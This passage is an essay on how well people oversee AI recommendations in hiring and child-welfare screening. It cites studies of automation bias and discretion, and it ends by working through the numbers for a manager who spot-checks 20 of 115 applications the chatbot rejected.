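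Experiments on hiring give his worry some support. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 résumés each with advice from AI. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. Participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates when the recommendations were unbiased or absent, but favoured the same group as a biased AI up to 90 percent of the time. No real jobs were at stake in these experiments, but the second result is worrying because oversight is partly meant to prevent such bias.

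Overruling the system more often doesn't solve the problem either. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, and it can't show whether the test was fair. Still, the managers' judgement doesn't seem to have improved hiring as defenders of human discretion would hope.

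The most encouraging evidence comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program shows staff a risk score to help them decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff responded when a technical fault caused the program to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later estimated that following the program alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the rates at which Black and white children in the county were selected for investigation. Under the staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

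The Allegheny staff could notice when a score didn't fit the case because they had other sources, including the caller's account and county records. The manager who reads only the chatbot's output has nothing to compare it with. This difference may explain more of the conflicting results than anything about the people involved, but the studies can't confirm it because they used different tasks and systems.

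The manager could make such a comparison by reading 20 of the 115 applications he didn't shortlist for interview, chosen at random, before he sends out any rejections. At five minutes each, this would take him an hour and 40 minutes. If 12 of the 115 deserved an interview, he would have a 91 percent chance of reading at least one of them. But if the chatbot had wrongly passed over only one person, he would have a 17 percent chance of finding her. Sampling can reveal that a ranking often goes wrong, but it does little to protect a particular applicant. To be protected, she needs a way to ask someone to read her application, and that person needs the time and authority to invite her to an interview.
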